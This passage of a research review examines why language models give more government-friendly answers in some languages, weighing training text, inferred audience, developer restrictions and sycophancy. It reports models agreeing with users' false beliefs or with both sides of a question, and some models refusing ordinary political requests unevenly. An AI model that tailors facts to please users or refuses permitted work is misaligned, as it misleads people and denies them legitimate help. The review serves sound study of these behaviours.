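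The result for traditional Chinese helps to separate the corpus explanation from the idea that the model adapts to its reader. Many people who read traditional characters live in Taiwan and Hong Kong, where the Chinese government has many critics. If the model were adapting to these readers, we would not expect it to become more favourable to Beijing, but it did.

Training moved the model's Japanese answers more than its Russian ones, although the Japanese public has some of the least favourable views of China in the world and Russians are much friendlier. This is perhaps even stronger evidence that the model was not fitting its answers to its readers' opinions.

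Waight and colleagues attribute the order to shared tokens. A token is a word, character or piece of a word that the model treats as one unit. Traditional Chinese shares many characters with simplified Chinese, Japanese shares fewer and Korean fewer still, so what the model learned from the articles carried over in roughly that order.

This is good evidence that the added text caused the change, since the researchers changed nothing else. It is weaker evidence that models don't adjust their answers to the likely reader. A small model with limited Chinese ability may not associate traditional characters with Taiwan, whereas a current commercial model almost certainly does. The smaller effect in traditional than in simplified Chinese would also be expected if the model adjusted somewhat to its likely readers. A stricter test would use a more capable model and put the questions in Taiwanese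 vocabulary as well as traditional characters.

A difference between the two scripts is harder to interpret in a commercial model. *Do language models favor their home countries?* found that DeepSeek rated Xi more highly than other companies' models did, especially in simplified Chinese. The higher rating could come from the training text, since text in simplified characters comes mostly from the mainland. But the script also suggests a mainland reader, which could affect the rating directly or through rules that DeepSeek's developer may have set for such readers.

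### Why a fact can stay in one language

If a model stored each fact once and could express it in any language, Chinese articles would change its English answers as much as its Chinese ones. Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, measured how far models are from this ideal. They invented 2,048 facts, such as that a company called Cultramive sells silver-plated bicycles, and mixed texts about them into the pretraining of new models. Each fact appeared 0, 20, 100 or 1,000 times in each of two languages. They then fitted the equation

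accuracy in A = α + β_A N_A + β_B N_B

where N_A and N_B are the number of times the fact appeared in languages A and B, and each β is the accuracy gained per appearance. The transfer score is 100 × β_B / β_A. If reading about a fact in Arabic helped the model answer in English as much as reading about it in English, the score would be 100 per cent.

| Training | Transfer score |
|---|---|
| English and Arabic, small model | 0.9% |
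| English and Russian | 1.9% |
| Two languages, model about 20 times larger | 5.9% |
| Two copies of English with separate tokens | −2.6% |
| The same, with 20 per cent of each token's representation shared | 8.6% |
| The same, with 50 per cent shared | 82.7% |
| English and Arabic, with Arabic words converted to English ones | up to 12.6% |

At 0.9 per cent, a model needs about 110 texts in the other language to learn as much as it does from one text in the language of the question. The experiment with two copies of English shows that this separation can occur without differences in grammar or culture. The copies had identical wording, but every token in the second had a different number, and that alone stopped the model from using facts learned in one copy to answer questions in the other (the score of −2.6 per cent is effectively zero). Converting Arabic words to English ones helped much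 less than sharing tokens between the copies, so real languages probably have other barriers too.

Commercial models clearly share more than this, or they could not name Marconi in nearly every language. They are much larger, were trained on many translations of the same material and have gone through post-training. Still, other work on trained models also finds only partial transfer. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) continued a model's pretraining on Persian text with every mention of certain people and things removed. For facts the model had learned in English, its transfer score in Persian was 39.9 per cent, compared with a baseline of 26.0 per cent, so some knowledge had transferred but most had not.

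*Beyond the Rosetta Stone* (2025) found in controlled experiments that models failed to transfer facts between languages when they formed a separate representation of the fact in each language. These separate representations formed very early in training, and whether they formed depended on how easily the model could detect a text's language and how much the language revealed about the content. If the same is true of large models, contested facts should transfer especially badly. Russian and Ukrainian texts give nearly the same boiling point for water but different accounts of Crimea, so separate representations would improve a model's predictions more for Crimea than for the boiling point.

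*Cross-lingual Functional Vectors for Emotion Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises earlier studies in which models' reasoning relied on representations shared between languages, while their later layers selected words in a particular language. In some models the shared representations resemble English, so English acts as an internal pivot between the question and the answer. Waight and colleagues treat English as a reasonable baseline partly for this reason. A pivot should make answers in different languages more alike, but they would still differ if the wording of the question affected which facts the model recalled.

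Estimates of how much a model shares between languages also depend on the measure used. Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, compared four measures on 21 models and found that the measures gave conflicting results. After the researchers controlled for differences such as model size, only one measure still correlated with how well the models transferred skills between languages. A claim that a model "thinks in one shared language" therefore needs behavioural evidence too.

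Partial transfer may help explain why Weeber and colleagues found so few differences between English, German, French, Spanish and Italian. These languages share an alphabet and many word fragments, so claims should transfer between them more easily than between English and Chinese. But people writing in those five languages may also disagree less about the policies in that study.

### Commercial models in Chinese and English

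To look for the same pattern in commercial models, Waight and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 about political leaders, institutions and systems in both languages. Nine research assistants then compared each pair of answers, with both shown in the same language, and picked the one that was more positive about its subject, without knowing which came from the Chinese prompt. For questions about China, they picked the answer from the Chinese prompt 75.3 per cent of the time. For questions about other countries, the figure was 52.8 per cent, no different from chance.

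The control questions make it unlikely that GPT-3.5 is generally warmer in Chinese, as the models in Lim and Röttger's study seemed to be. However, the average of 52.8 per cent includes some questions about other countries for which the assistants clearly preferred the Chinese version and others for which they clearly preferred the English one. In a larger set of comparisons judged by language models, several models were also more favourable to Russia and North Korea in Chinese, but there was no clear pattern for the United States or the United Kingdom. This fits the corpus explanation, because Chinese state media is friendlier to Russia and North Korea than to the United States. The models might also answer this way because they expect Chinese speakers to share those sympathies.

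On questions about China, the judges preferred the answer from the Chinese prompt 72.6 per cent of the time for GPT-3.5, 84.0 per cent for GPT-4o, 68.8 per cent for Claude Sonnet and 88.2 per cent for the larger Claude Opus. These percentages measure how consistently the answers differ, not by how much. The answers from one language could be preferred every time even if each contained only one extra compliment.

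The researchers then used questions written by real people. They took 822 prompts that mentioned Xi or the Chinese Communist Party from WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations, and 130 more from two Chinese question-and-answer sites. Again, all the models answered more favourably in Chinese. About half the political requests in a sample of the Chinese WildChat conversations were for essays or work documents, so the difference could also affect people who never asked the chatbot for an opinion.

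The *Nature* results come from models that their developers have since replaced. *Model Audit*, another page on the project's website, repeats the comparison with nine newer models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3. All nine were more favourable to China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English, so two years of development had not removed the gap.

Many of the questions are about opinions, such as whether Xi is a good leader. Others are closer to contested facts, such as whether China's legislature provides checks on executive power, but the judges scored how favourable each answer was, not whether it was true. So the studies are better evidence that text changes how favourable a model's answers are than that it leads to answers denying a documented event.

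### Press freedom in 37 countries

If state media affects answers in Chinese, other governments that control the press should have a similar influence in their own languages. To check this, the researchers chose 37 countries, each home to at least 70 per cent of the world's speakers of its language. They asked four models roughly 134 questions about each country's politics, in both that language and English.

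The less free a country's press, the more the models' answers in its own language favoured those in power, compared with their answers in English. The countries with the least press freedom included Turkmenistan, Vietnam and Türkiye. In the countries with the most, such as Norway and Estonia, answers were about equally favourable in both languages, except that the GPT models were somewhat more critical in the local one. This pattern would make sense if models learn from what the local press publishes, since a free press publishes a good deal of criticism of its own government. It is harder to explain as flattery of the user's country, which would make answers in the local language more favourable everywhere.

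The countries also differ in other ways. There is much less text online in Turkmen than in Norwegian, and a model that handles a language poorly might produce bland praise. If that explained the difference, answers about the United States should also have been more favourable in Turkmen, but the researchers generally did not find the same pattern when they asked about the United States in the same languages. They also left out countries whose languages GPT-4o translated unreliably.

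These checks don't rule out the possibility that the model infers its audience from the language and adjusts its answers to suit. People in countries with controlled media may approve of their governments more, or at least say so to pollsters, and a model that matched its answers to those views would produce a similar graph. The researchers acknowledge that this result is only a correlation and that each of their six studies has other possible explanations, but they argue that state control of the media best explains all the studies together.

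The pattern has also persisted in newer models. *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, an article by the researchers in Good Authority, shows it for GPT-5.5. *Cross-National Audit*, on the project's website, describes the method for testing nine newer models and excludes any question that a model refused in either language. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 33.6 per cent of the questions and GPT-5.5 only 2.5 per cent, so DeepSeek's results cover a smaller and probably less sensitive set of questions.

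The researchers could identify only some of the text that the Chinese government influences, and almost none of the indirect effects of that influence, such as critical writing that went unpublished because of censorship. Also, no one outside the companies can retrain a commercial model without state media to see how its answers would change.

### Pages found by searching

Text can also affect an answer through web retrieval, so someone who asks in Mandarin may get an answer based on Mandarin pages. News articles about events after training can affect the answer only in this way. Waight and colleagues note that state outlets often leave their articles free to read, while many independent newspapers charge. They were writing about training data, but free articles are also easier for a chatbot to retrieve.

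NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, tested eleven chatbots in two languages on ten false claims spread by Chinese state media or pro-China social media users. Half of the claims concerned international news, including the war in Iran, and the chatbots may have relied on retrieval to answer questions about them. But comparing the answers in the two languages doesn't show whether a chatbot took a false claim from a page it had just retrieved or from its training.

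A researcher could separate the two routes by asking each question in both languages under three conditions: with search turned off, with the chatbot doing its own search, and with the same pages supplied in both languages. A gap that appears only when the chatbot does its own search must come from the pages it finds. If a gap remains with search turned off, those pages can't be the whole cause.

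A chatbot sometimes finds pages in a different language from the question, as happened when the BBC asked questions in Hindi. Li and colleagues found that state media changed answers most when it was in English, so a government that publishes in English could influence answers in many languages.

### Restrictions set by the developer

A Chinese company has to follow its government's rules on political content, and those rules could make its model favour Beijing whatever text the model learned from. Comparing Chinese and Western models in both languages helps separate the effect of the rules from the effect of the text. Rules that apply to DeepSeek can't explain why GPT-4o is more favourable to China in Chinese than in English. And if DeepSeek is also unusually favourable to China in English, the query language isn't the reason.

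Both patterns occur. Western models show a clear gap between the languages, while an earlier DeepSeek model, R1, gave a more favourable answer than GPT-4o to 99 per cent of the questions about China, in English as well as Chinese. DeepSeek V4 Pro's gap is unusually small, and its answer to the Chinese prompt was the more favourable one in about 59 per cent of comparisons. Its English answers already call China's political system a "whole-process people's democracy", which leaves little room for the Chinese answers to be more favourable, so the small gap does not show that the model is fairly neutral.

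For this reason, the researchers also compared the models directly with one another. *Cross-Model Audit* treats each combination of model and language as a player in a tournament and gives it a strength *s*, estimated from the judges' choices. The chance that player *i* gives a more favourable answer than player *j* is

s_i / (s_i + s_j)

On questions about China, DeepSeek V4 Pro would win about 98 per cent of comparisons with the average model, or odds of about 40 to 1.

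*Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators* (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024) made a similar comparison with more models and languages. The researchers asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures in the six official languages of the United Nations. In a new conversation, each model then rated how positive the writer of its own description seemed about the person. Across all the models, Chinese prompts led to relatively favourable descriptions of supporters of the People's Republic of China, and Russian prompts did the same for supporters of Russia or the Soviet Union.

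The country where a model was made had a broadly similar effect, and the two effects added together. Chinese models answering in Chinese were much more positive about Chinese, Soviet and North Korean leaders than American models answering in English. The American models were more positive about Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists. Each model rated its own descriptions in the language of the prompt, so some of the difference between languages could come from the ratings. The study is still good evidence that the prompt's language and the model's country of origin both matter.

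A model's country of origin can affect its answers through more than restrictions. A Chinese developer may also use more Chinese text in pretraining, or different people to rate answers in post-training. The audit in *Do language models favor their home countries?* found signs of both restrictions and foreign text in DeepSeek. When DeepSeek rated Xi, its written reasoning routinely mentioned avoiding sensitive topics such as Taiwan and Xinjiang, which suggests a restriction. But of the countries and organisations in the survey, it rated Taiwan and Japan highest, which Beijing is unlikely to have wanted. The researchers think it inherited such views from its training data, much of which is in English.

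Western models have restrictions too. *'Multi-part case study on China's media'* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports a test in which the Oversight Board, an independent body set up by Meta, asked ten commercial models for material criticising political leaders. On average, the models refused 34 per cent of requests about countries with restrictive speech laws and 14 per cent of those about freer countries. Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a protest flyer about Xi Jinping but wrote all five about Donald Trump. The board ran the tests from Australia, so Chinese law didn't apply to the person asking.

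These refusals depended on who the request was about. They would create a difference between languages only if a model refused more often in one language than another, as Gemini 3.1 Pro did with Swiss referendums in German and Romansh. *Model Audit* reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 23.8 per cent of its questions in one or both languages and DeepSeek V4 Pro 22.5 per cent. Separate refusal rates for Chinese and English would show whether restrictions add to the gap that remains among the questions they answered.

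## Testing whether the model infers who is asking

When someone asks a question in Chinese, the model may draw on what it learned from Chinese text, and it may also infer that the user lives in China. Most audits can't separate these causes because both would shift the answer in the same direction. The traditional Chinese result suggests that text has an effect of its own, but it came from a small retrained model. A more direct test is to give the model conflicting cues, for example by asking in Chinese as a user who says they are Canadian.

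### Crossing the language with the country

In 2016, an international tribunal ruled that China had no legal basis for claiming historic rights over most of the South China Sea. The Chinese government says the ruling isn't binding. Suppose a researcher asks a model in English and in Chinese whether the ruling is binding, and starts each question with either "I am from Canada" or "I am from China". The researcher scores the answers from 0 (fully accepts the tribunal's view) to 10 (fully accepts Beijing's view). The scores below are invented, and each represents an average over several wordings and many runs.

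| Invented scores | "I am from Canada" | "I am from China" |
|---|---|---|
| Question in English | 2 | 3 |
| Question in Chinese | 5 | 6 |

To find the effect of the language, the researcher compares the rows within each column and takes the average. To find the effect of the country, the researcher compares the columns within each row.

effect of language = ((5 − 2) + (6 − 3)) / 2 = 3

effect of country = ((3 − 2) + (6 − 5)) / 2 = 1

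The researcher also needs to ask the question without naming a country, as most users do. Suppose those answers score 2 in English and 6 in Chinese, a gap of 4 points, and the gap falls to 3 points when the user names a country, whichever country it is. Then about 1 of the 4 points probably came from the model's guess about where the user lives, and the other 3 came from something else, such as the training text.

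If the inferred audience were the only cause, the gap would disappear once the user named a country. A Canadian would get an answer scoring 2 in either language, and a user from China would get a 6. If the corpus were the only cause, naming a country would make no difference, and the answers in Chinese would score 6 for both users.

The two cues can also strengthen each other. If the bottom-right score were 9 instead of 6, naming China would add 4 points in Chinese but only 1 in English. This could happen if the model adapts to users from China but learned Beijing's arguments mainly from Chinese text. The averages would hide this, so a study should report all four scores.

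If a gap remains after the user names a country, the model may still be adapting to its audience. Many Canadians who write in Chinese have family from China, and the model may infer that the user does too. Adding "I grew up in Toronto and learned Chinese at university" to some prompts would help to test this. The word "China" may also make the model more likely to give Chinese accounts, even when it doesn't describe the user, so other prompts could apply it to someone else, as in "My neighbour is from China".

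Almost any added sentence can change an answer. When Abboud and colleagues added a line giving the user's nationality to questions about international conflicts, the answers changed by an average of 2.06 to 4.22 points on a 15-point scale, depending on the model, but mostly not in the user's favour. The researchers think part of this change came from adding a line, whatever it said. Testing a control sentence that names no country, such as "I am forty years old", would show how large that part is.

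The language of the added sentence may matter as well. In *Calibrated to Whom?*, Asseri and Asseri (2026) gave Saudi and American personas to JEV, a model that returns a probability for each answer option instead of writing text. The personas' values differed less in Arabic than in English. They traced this mainly to the language of the questions by putting the persona description in one language and the questions in the other. The same method could show whether "I am from Canada" changes the answer to a Chinese question more when that sentence is in English.

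### Earlier work on implicit personalisation

Researchers studied this kind of guessing before applying it to differences between languages. *Implicit Personalization in Language Models* (Jin, Heil and colleagues, 2024) defines implicit personalisation as inferring a user's background from how they ask a question and tailoring the answer to it. For example, someone who asks "What color is a football?" is probably American and wants to hear "brown", while someone who writes "colour" probably means the black and white ball.

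In their causal model, the wording of a question affects the answer by two routes, through the question's meaning and through the background that the model infers. Implicit personalisation occurs if there are two backgrounds, b₀ and b₁, for which

P(Y | do(B = b₀)) ≠ P(Y | do(B = b₁))

where Y is the answer, B is the inferred background and "do" means that the researcher sets it from outside. Nobody could reach into a model and set B directly, so Jin and colleagues proposed rewriting the question in the style of another group while keeping its meaning, then comparing the answers.

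This works reasonably well for "color" and "colour", but translating a question into Russian changes both the user's apparent background and which parts of the training text the model is likely to draw on. Drawing on different text is a third way the question can affect the answer, so a different answer in Russian doesn't establish implicit personalisation. The researcher has to vary the user's country separately from the language.

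*Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (2026) put 60 questions about public rules and services to seven models in two languages without naming a country. The models tended to apply a different country's rules depending on the language, and instructions from the operator did not remove the tendency. This result has the same ambiguity, since it could arise because a model infers where the user lives or because most text in a given language about a topic such as unemployment insurance describes one country's system.

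A model can also infer a user's background without using it. *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (2026) tested conversations with six levels of cue, from none to "I am from [country]". The answers to some questions depended on the user's country, such as 104 °F for an American and 40 °C for a French user. Models often recognised the background but didn't adjust the answer. So evidence that a model has guessed the user's country doesn't show that the guess causes a language effect.

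Telling a model the user's country may also not have the same effect as letting the model infer it. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) signalled the race and gender of American users through names, dialect, earlier conversations or a plain statement, then asked three models for medical, salary and legal advice. The changes in the answers had an average correlation of only about 0.66 when different cues signalled the same racial group, compared with about 0.98 when the same cue signalled different racial groups. The changes produced by dialect, the cue most like a change of language, correlated least with those produced by the other cues, at about 0.49.

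The study gives a reason for caution, although it didn't test nationality or contested facts. Telling a model "I am from China" might change its answer in ways that the model's own guess about the user, based on Chinese characters, would not.

### Values when the user names a country

Wedgwood and colleagues, whose GPT-5.4 result appeared earlier, asked their 101 World Values Survey questions in seven languages, covering 13 language-country pairs. They used four kinds of prompt. The first changed only the language. The second also said which country the user was from, the third told the model to answer as if it were from that country, and the fourth asked it to predict how someone from that country would answer.

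In the table, "shift" is the average distance from the model's English answer, on a scale from 0 to 1. "Towards people's answers" is how much closer the model's answers came to those of survey respondents who matched the language, or the language and country. A negative number means the model's answers moved away from theirs.

| Model | Shift: language only | Shift: user's country added | Towards people's answers: language only | Towards people's answers: user's country added |
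|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.137 | 0.166 | −0.005 | 0.007 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.105 | 0.150 | −0.010 | 0.018 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.128 | 0.168 | 0.012 | 0.038 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.128 | 0.169 | −0.034 | −0.007 |

The researchers conclude that naming a country generally moves answers more than language does. But according to their appendix, the prompts that named a country were also written in its language, so a user from Mexico wrote in Spanish and a user from Russia in Russian. The second column therefore includes the effect of language, and only the increase over the first column, about 0.03 to 0.045, comes from naming the country.

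Even that increase is hard to interpret. It is closer to a minimum for the effect of the country than an estimate of it, because both shifts are distances from the English answer, and two answers can be equally far from it in different directions. Three of the 13 combinations, for users from Britain, Kenya and the United States, were in English, so for them changing "only the language" changes nothing. If the averages include these three, they understate the effect of language in the other ten, and much of the increase could come from including them.

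The number of responses implies that each model answered each version once, so the study can't show how much of the shift is due to chance. It also included no English prompts written as if by a user from China and no Chinese prompts written as if by a user from Canada.

The most useful evidence on audience inference comes from the prediction prompt, which asked GPT-5.4 how a person from the country would answer. With this prompt, its answers moved 0.073 closer to those of real respondents, about a fifth of the original distance. So GPT-5.4 had some information about opinions in these countries, but the language of the question alone didn't bring its answers closer to them. If the model inferred the user's country from the language, it evidently didn't use that inference to match the country's opinions. It could still have used the inference to choose examples, which a multiple-choice survey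 wouldn't detect.

By contrast, Jeripity Venkata found that GPT-5.4's advice followed the user's stated country regardless of the language. This is what we would expect if the model uses language mainly as a clue to the user's country. However, the finding supports this explanation only if language affected the advice before the user named a country.

### Assigned nationalities

*Navigating the Political Compass* (2025) seems to contradict Wedgwood and colleagues' conclusion. Helwe, Balalau and Ceolin gave the Political Compass to 15 models in English with 50 nationalities, in up to 33 languages without a nationality, and with both. For each set of results, they measured how far scores lay from the model's average position. On a compass whose axes run from −10 to 10, the average distance was 1.24 points for nationalities, 3.15 for languages and 3.00 for both. By this measure, language mattered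 about two and a half times as much as nationality.

These distances measure how much the results differed from one another, not how far they moved from a neutral answer. If every nationality had pushed a model three points to the left, the distance for nationalities would have been zero. Faulty translation and weak ability in some languages would also make results differ across languages but not across nationalities, because all the nationality prompts in that comparison were in English. In Thai, all the models answered "strongly disagree" to everything, which the researchers suspect was partly a translation problem.

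Helwe and colleagues also ran a fairer comparison, changing only the language or only the nationality. Switching from English to another language produced a statistically significant shift in 19 of 30 tests (two axes for each of 15 models), and adding a nationality did so in 11. This supports a larger role for language, though by a smaller margin than the distances suggest. For GPT-4o, language had no significant effect on either axis, while nationality had a significant effect on the social axis.

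The appendix resolves much of the disagreement with Wedgwood and colleagues, since language probably produced most of the shift in their country prompts too. The remaining difference is in the wording of the prompts. Helwe and colleagues began theirs with "As a French citizen,", which assigns the model a persona, whereas "I am from France" describes the person who will read the answer. Adopting a French voice when instructed to doesn't show that a model would adapt to a French reader without an instruction.

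The difference can be very large for contested history. In *Geopolitical biases in LLMs*, GPT-4o-mini chose the Chinese view of disputes with the United States 21.4 per cent of the time when asked in English and 42.9 per cent when asked in Chinese. When the researchers told it in English that it was a Chinese patriot and had to answer from the Chinese perspective, the figure was 92.9 per cent. This shows that the model could recognise and select the Chinese position, but it is almost no evidence of what the model would tell a Chinese user who asked an ordinary question.

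The wording of some questions unintentionally confuses the persona with the user. Kim and Kim asked about "your country", which literally means the model's country, and GPT-4 often replied that it was an AI and had no country.

*Made-in China, Thinking in America* (Haslett, Huang and colleagues, 2025) also uses personas and has the most complete set of language and nationality combinations. It tests ten Chinese and ten American models in Chinese and English, with a Chinese persona, an American persona or none, and repeats each combination 20 times. The combinations include mismatches, such as questions in Chinese to a model instructed "You are an American national".

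On 19 ethical questions from the World Values Survey, using participants' own language made the models' answers more similar to theirs by 0.042 on a scale from −1 to 1, and assigning the models the participants' nationality did so by 0.038. On a second questionnaire, about moral principles, the increases were 0.017 and 0.014. The effect of language was nearly the same whether or not the assigned nationality matched it. This is evidence that language doesn't work only by suggesting a nationality, because naming one explicitly should then have removed most of the effect.

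That is good evidence that language also influences expressed values in some other way. But both effects were small compared with the models' general resemblance to American participants. Haslett and colleagues also assigned the nationality to the model, not the user, so a model could write as an American and still infer from the Chinese text that its reader is Chinese.

### Language and location in product recommendations

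A chatbot may have a user's location even if the user never states it, because its website can estimate the location from the user's internet connection. Żatuchin (2026), in *The Language of the Question Selects the Market*, used this to create mismatches between language and location. In August 2026, he used ChatGPT's website without logging in and asked it to recommend accounting software for freelancers. He used connections in several countries and asked each question six times.

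| Connection | Query language | Runs naming the leading local product |
|---|---|---|
| Istanbul | Turkish | 6 of 6 |
| Istanbul | English | 0 of 6 |
| Berlin | German | 6 of 6 |
| Berlin | Turkish | 5 of 6 |
| Berlin | English | 3 of 6 |
| Tallinn | Estonian | 6 of 6 |
| Tallinn | Russian | 4 of 6 |
| Tallinn | English | 0 of 6 |

"Local" here refers to the country the user connected from. When asked in Turkish from Berlin, ChatGPT mostly listed German products, described in Turkish, and some answers began by assuming that the user worked in Germany. When asked in Russian from Tallinn, it listed Estonian products and none from Russia. ChatGPT therefore didn't assume that Turkish speakers were in Türkiye when it had better evidence of their location.

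Language still mattered a great deal. When asked in English from Tallinn, ChatGPT named no Estonian products, although two of the six answers mentioned that the user was in Estonia and recommended software suited to local tax rules. ChatGPT had the location and the relevant knowledge but didn't use them to choose the products. Żatuchin concludes that language determines whether the answer is local, and the internet connection determines which country counts as local.

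Each combination was run only six times, but contrasts such as six against none are unlikely to be chance. ChatGPT's top recommendation was much less stable and changed between identical runs for four of six kinds of software. Żatuchin also asked about project management software as a control and found no local products in any language. He runs a company that sells measurements of how often chatbots mention brands, so he has a commercial interest in the finding. Because the website showed no sources, he couldn't tell whether language affected the model itself or the pages it retrieved.

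These results are the clearest evidence that a commercial chatbot adapts to an inferred audience, but they concern what is relevant to a user in a given place. A freelancer in Berlin needs software that handles German tax, whatever language they speak. The study doesn't show whether a Russian speaker in Tallinn and one in Moscow would get different accounts of Crimea. Still, the results mean that anyone auditing a chatbot through its website should record the connection and keep it the same. South Korea's intelligence service was presumably in Korea when it asked about kimchi in each language, in which case location can't explain the different answers.

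### Looking inside Qwen

All these experiments examine only a model's answers, so they can only suggest what it has inferred. In July 2026, a small pilot study looked for the inference directly. *Probing Latent Colombian Identity Inferences in Qwen2.5-7B with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Potes Velasco, Pérez Ladino and colleagues, 2026) tested an open Chinese model with 15 prompts in Spanish and the same 15 in English. In each language, five prompts mentioned Colombia clearly, five contained one subtle clue and five contained none.

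Potes Velasco and colleagues read the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text, with a tool that describes them in words. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents the tool, which is trained to produce descriptions from which a second program can rebuild the activation. Potes Velasco and colleagues report that the tool's developers had used it to show that a model represented a user as Russian before any word in the prompt made this clear. The developers traced the behaviour to mislabelled training data.

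The pilot study took a description at four points in each prompt. At the last point, seven of nine descriptions mentioned a nationality when the prompt contained a subtle clue, compared with two of ten when it contained no clue (p = 0.023). But many of the nationalities were wrong, such as Spanish or Turkish. With a subtle clue, the rates for Colombia, the correct country, were 0, 10, 20 and 11 per cent at the four points, the last of which represents a single description. Without a clue, the rate was zero throughout. Potes Velasco and colleagues call the result directional evidence, which is generous because the statistically significant test counted mentions of any nationality.

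The tool limits what such a study can show. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested whether a monitor could pick out the true description of an activation. The monitor picked it in all 320 comparisons with descriptions of other activations, but in only 56 to 64 per cent of comparisons with fluent versions of it that contained one or more false claims. Chance would be 50 per cent. A description can therefore capture the general subject of a prompt and still be wrong about a detail such as "the user is Colombian".

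The published rates also combine the Spanish and English prompts, so they don't show whether Spanish alone suggested a nationality. None of the reported results concerns a contested fact. A more informative experiment would be to find the part of an open model that represents the user's country, change it while keeping the Russian question the same, and see whether the answer about Crimea changes. That would come close to setting B directly, which Jin and colleagues considered impossible in 2024.

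### The missing test on contested facts

Models can adapt to a user's country when they know it. On questions about values, though, guessing the country doesn't seem to explain most of the effect of language. In the study by Haslett and colleagues, language changed the answers even when it didn't match the assigned nationality, but it moved them only slightly towards the opinions of that language's speakers. For three of the four models that Wedgwood and colleagues tested, language moved answers slightly away from its speakers' opinions. The way bilingual people adapt to a listener may therefore be a poor analogy for what models do, at least on survey questions.

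The results could be different for contested facts, but the evidence covers only some combinations of language and user's country. Abboud and colleagues varied the user's stated nationality in questions about international conflicts and found only a slight net shift towards the user's country, which was statistically significant for one model, Qwen3.5-397B. Two Qwen models also softened their answers when the user came from the aggressor's country. The study didn't vary the language. Chupilkin, Guey and colleagues, and most other audits of wars and inventions varied the language but not the user's country.

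None of these studies tests questions about a contested fact in every combination of language and user's country. The audit of inventions would be an easy place to start, because Guey and colleagues sent their questions without any accompanying instructions. Researchers would only need to add a sentence about the user and repeat the audit with a country that matches the question's language, one that doesn't, and no country at all.

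On the radio question, the models named Popov in 85 per cent of answers in Russian and 48 per cent in other languages. If they do this because they infer that the reader is Russian, the figure in Russian should fall to about 48 per cent when the user says "I am from Brazil". It should rise to about 85 per cent when a user writing in Portuguese says "I am from Russia". If the cause is the text in each language, Popov should appear about as often as before in both cases. The same test would matter more for questions about Bucha or Crimea, where adapting to the reader could change the model's account of events.

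## Testing for sycophancy

Adapting an answer to a Russian reader is sycophancy only if the model changes the substance to match what it infers the reader believes. Researchers can't easily observe that inference, so they usually state an opinion in the prompt and check whether the answer moves towards it.

### Measuring the pull of an opinion

The simplest test is to ask the same question in two separate conversations, once alone and once with a sentence such as "I believe the answer is X". Ranaldi and Pucci (2026), in *Learning Multilingual Agentic Policy to Control Sycophancy*, count an answer as sycophantic only if it matches the user's stated view and differs from the answer the model gave to the question alone.

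A sycophancy test also needs to ask each question without the user's opinion, because the model may already share it. Suppose a model gives the user's view on 40 of 100 questions when the user states no opinion, and on 70 when the user does. Its agreement rate is 70 per cent, but stating the opinion changed only 30 answers, half of the 60 that originally differed from the user's view.

A user's opinion alone can strongly affect a model's answer. In *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025), models agreed with users' incorrect beliefs 63.7 per cent of the time on average, ranging from 46.6 to 95.1 per cent. Whether the user claimed to be a beginner or an expert changed the rate by no more than 4.4 percentage points for any model.

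Another method is to state opposite opinions in separate conversations and check whether the model agrees with both. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026), the model agreed with users on opposite sides of the cats-or-dogs question in 100 and 95 per cent of trials, which is sycophancy. On remote work, it agreed with one side in 100 per cent of trials and the other in 10 per cent, which looks like a view it would have expressed anyway.

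Both methods need careful translation. In *Sounding vs. Being an Expert*, Maraia, Zanzotto and Ranaldi (2026) tested open models in English and in several variants of Spanish and Portuguese. Some models deferred more to a sophisticated tone than to stated credentials. A translator who turns a casual English opinion into formal Arabic could therefore raise the measured rate of sycophancy in Arabic.

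### How training on human approval can produce it

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common form of post-training, people compare pairs of answers and a second model learns to predict which one they will prefer. The developer then trains the chatbot to write answers to which this reward model gives high scores. The reward model usually assumes that

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

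where r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers. Suppose that raters who see two otherwise equal answers choose the one that agrees with the user 55 per cent of the time. The agreeing answer then scores ln(0.55 / 0.45), or about 0.20, more than the other. In theory, full training multiplies the odds of giving it by e^(0.20/β), where β sets the penalty for departing from the original model. If β is 0.1, a model that used to agree half the time would end up agreeing 88 per cent of the time.

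In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o and withdrew it within four days because the model agreed with users too readily. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes evidence that some kinds of sycophancy grow stronger after training on human preferences. It adds that earlier work often left unclear whether the cause was the learned scores, the training algorithm or both.

Raters in different languages may reward different things. Raters who consider it rude to contradict a stranger, for example, may give more credit for agreement. If raters in a second language chose the agreeing answer 52 per cent of the time instead of 55, the same calculation would give 69 per cent agreement instead of 88. This is only a hypothesis, because none of the studies in this section compares raters by language.

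Raters may also prefer answers that match their own politics. A model could then learn to favour one side in Turkish, for example, whatever the user believes. Stating an opinion in the prompt wouldn't reveal this bias, because the model wouldn't be reacting to the user. To detect it, a researcher would have to compare the model's answers in each language before and after post-training.

### Crossing the language with an opinion

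A researcher can test whether sycophancy causes a language effect by writing prompts in which the user states an opinion that most speakers of the prompt's language reject. If sycophancy is the cause, the model's answer should follow the stated opinion in each language. If the cause is the training text in each language, the language effect should remain.

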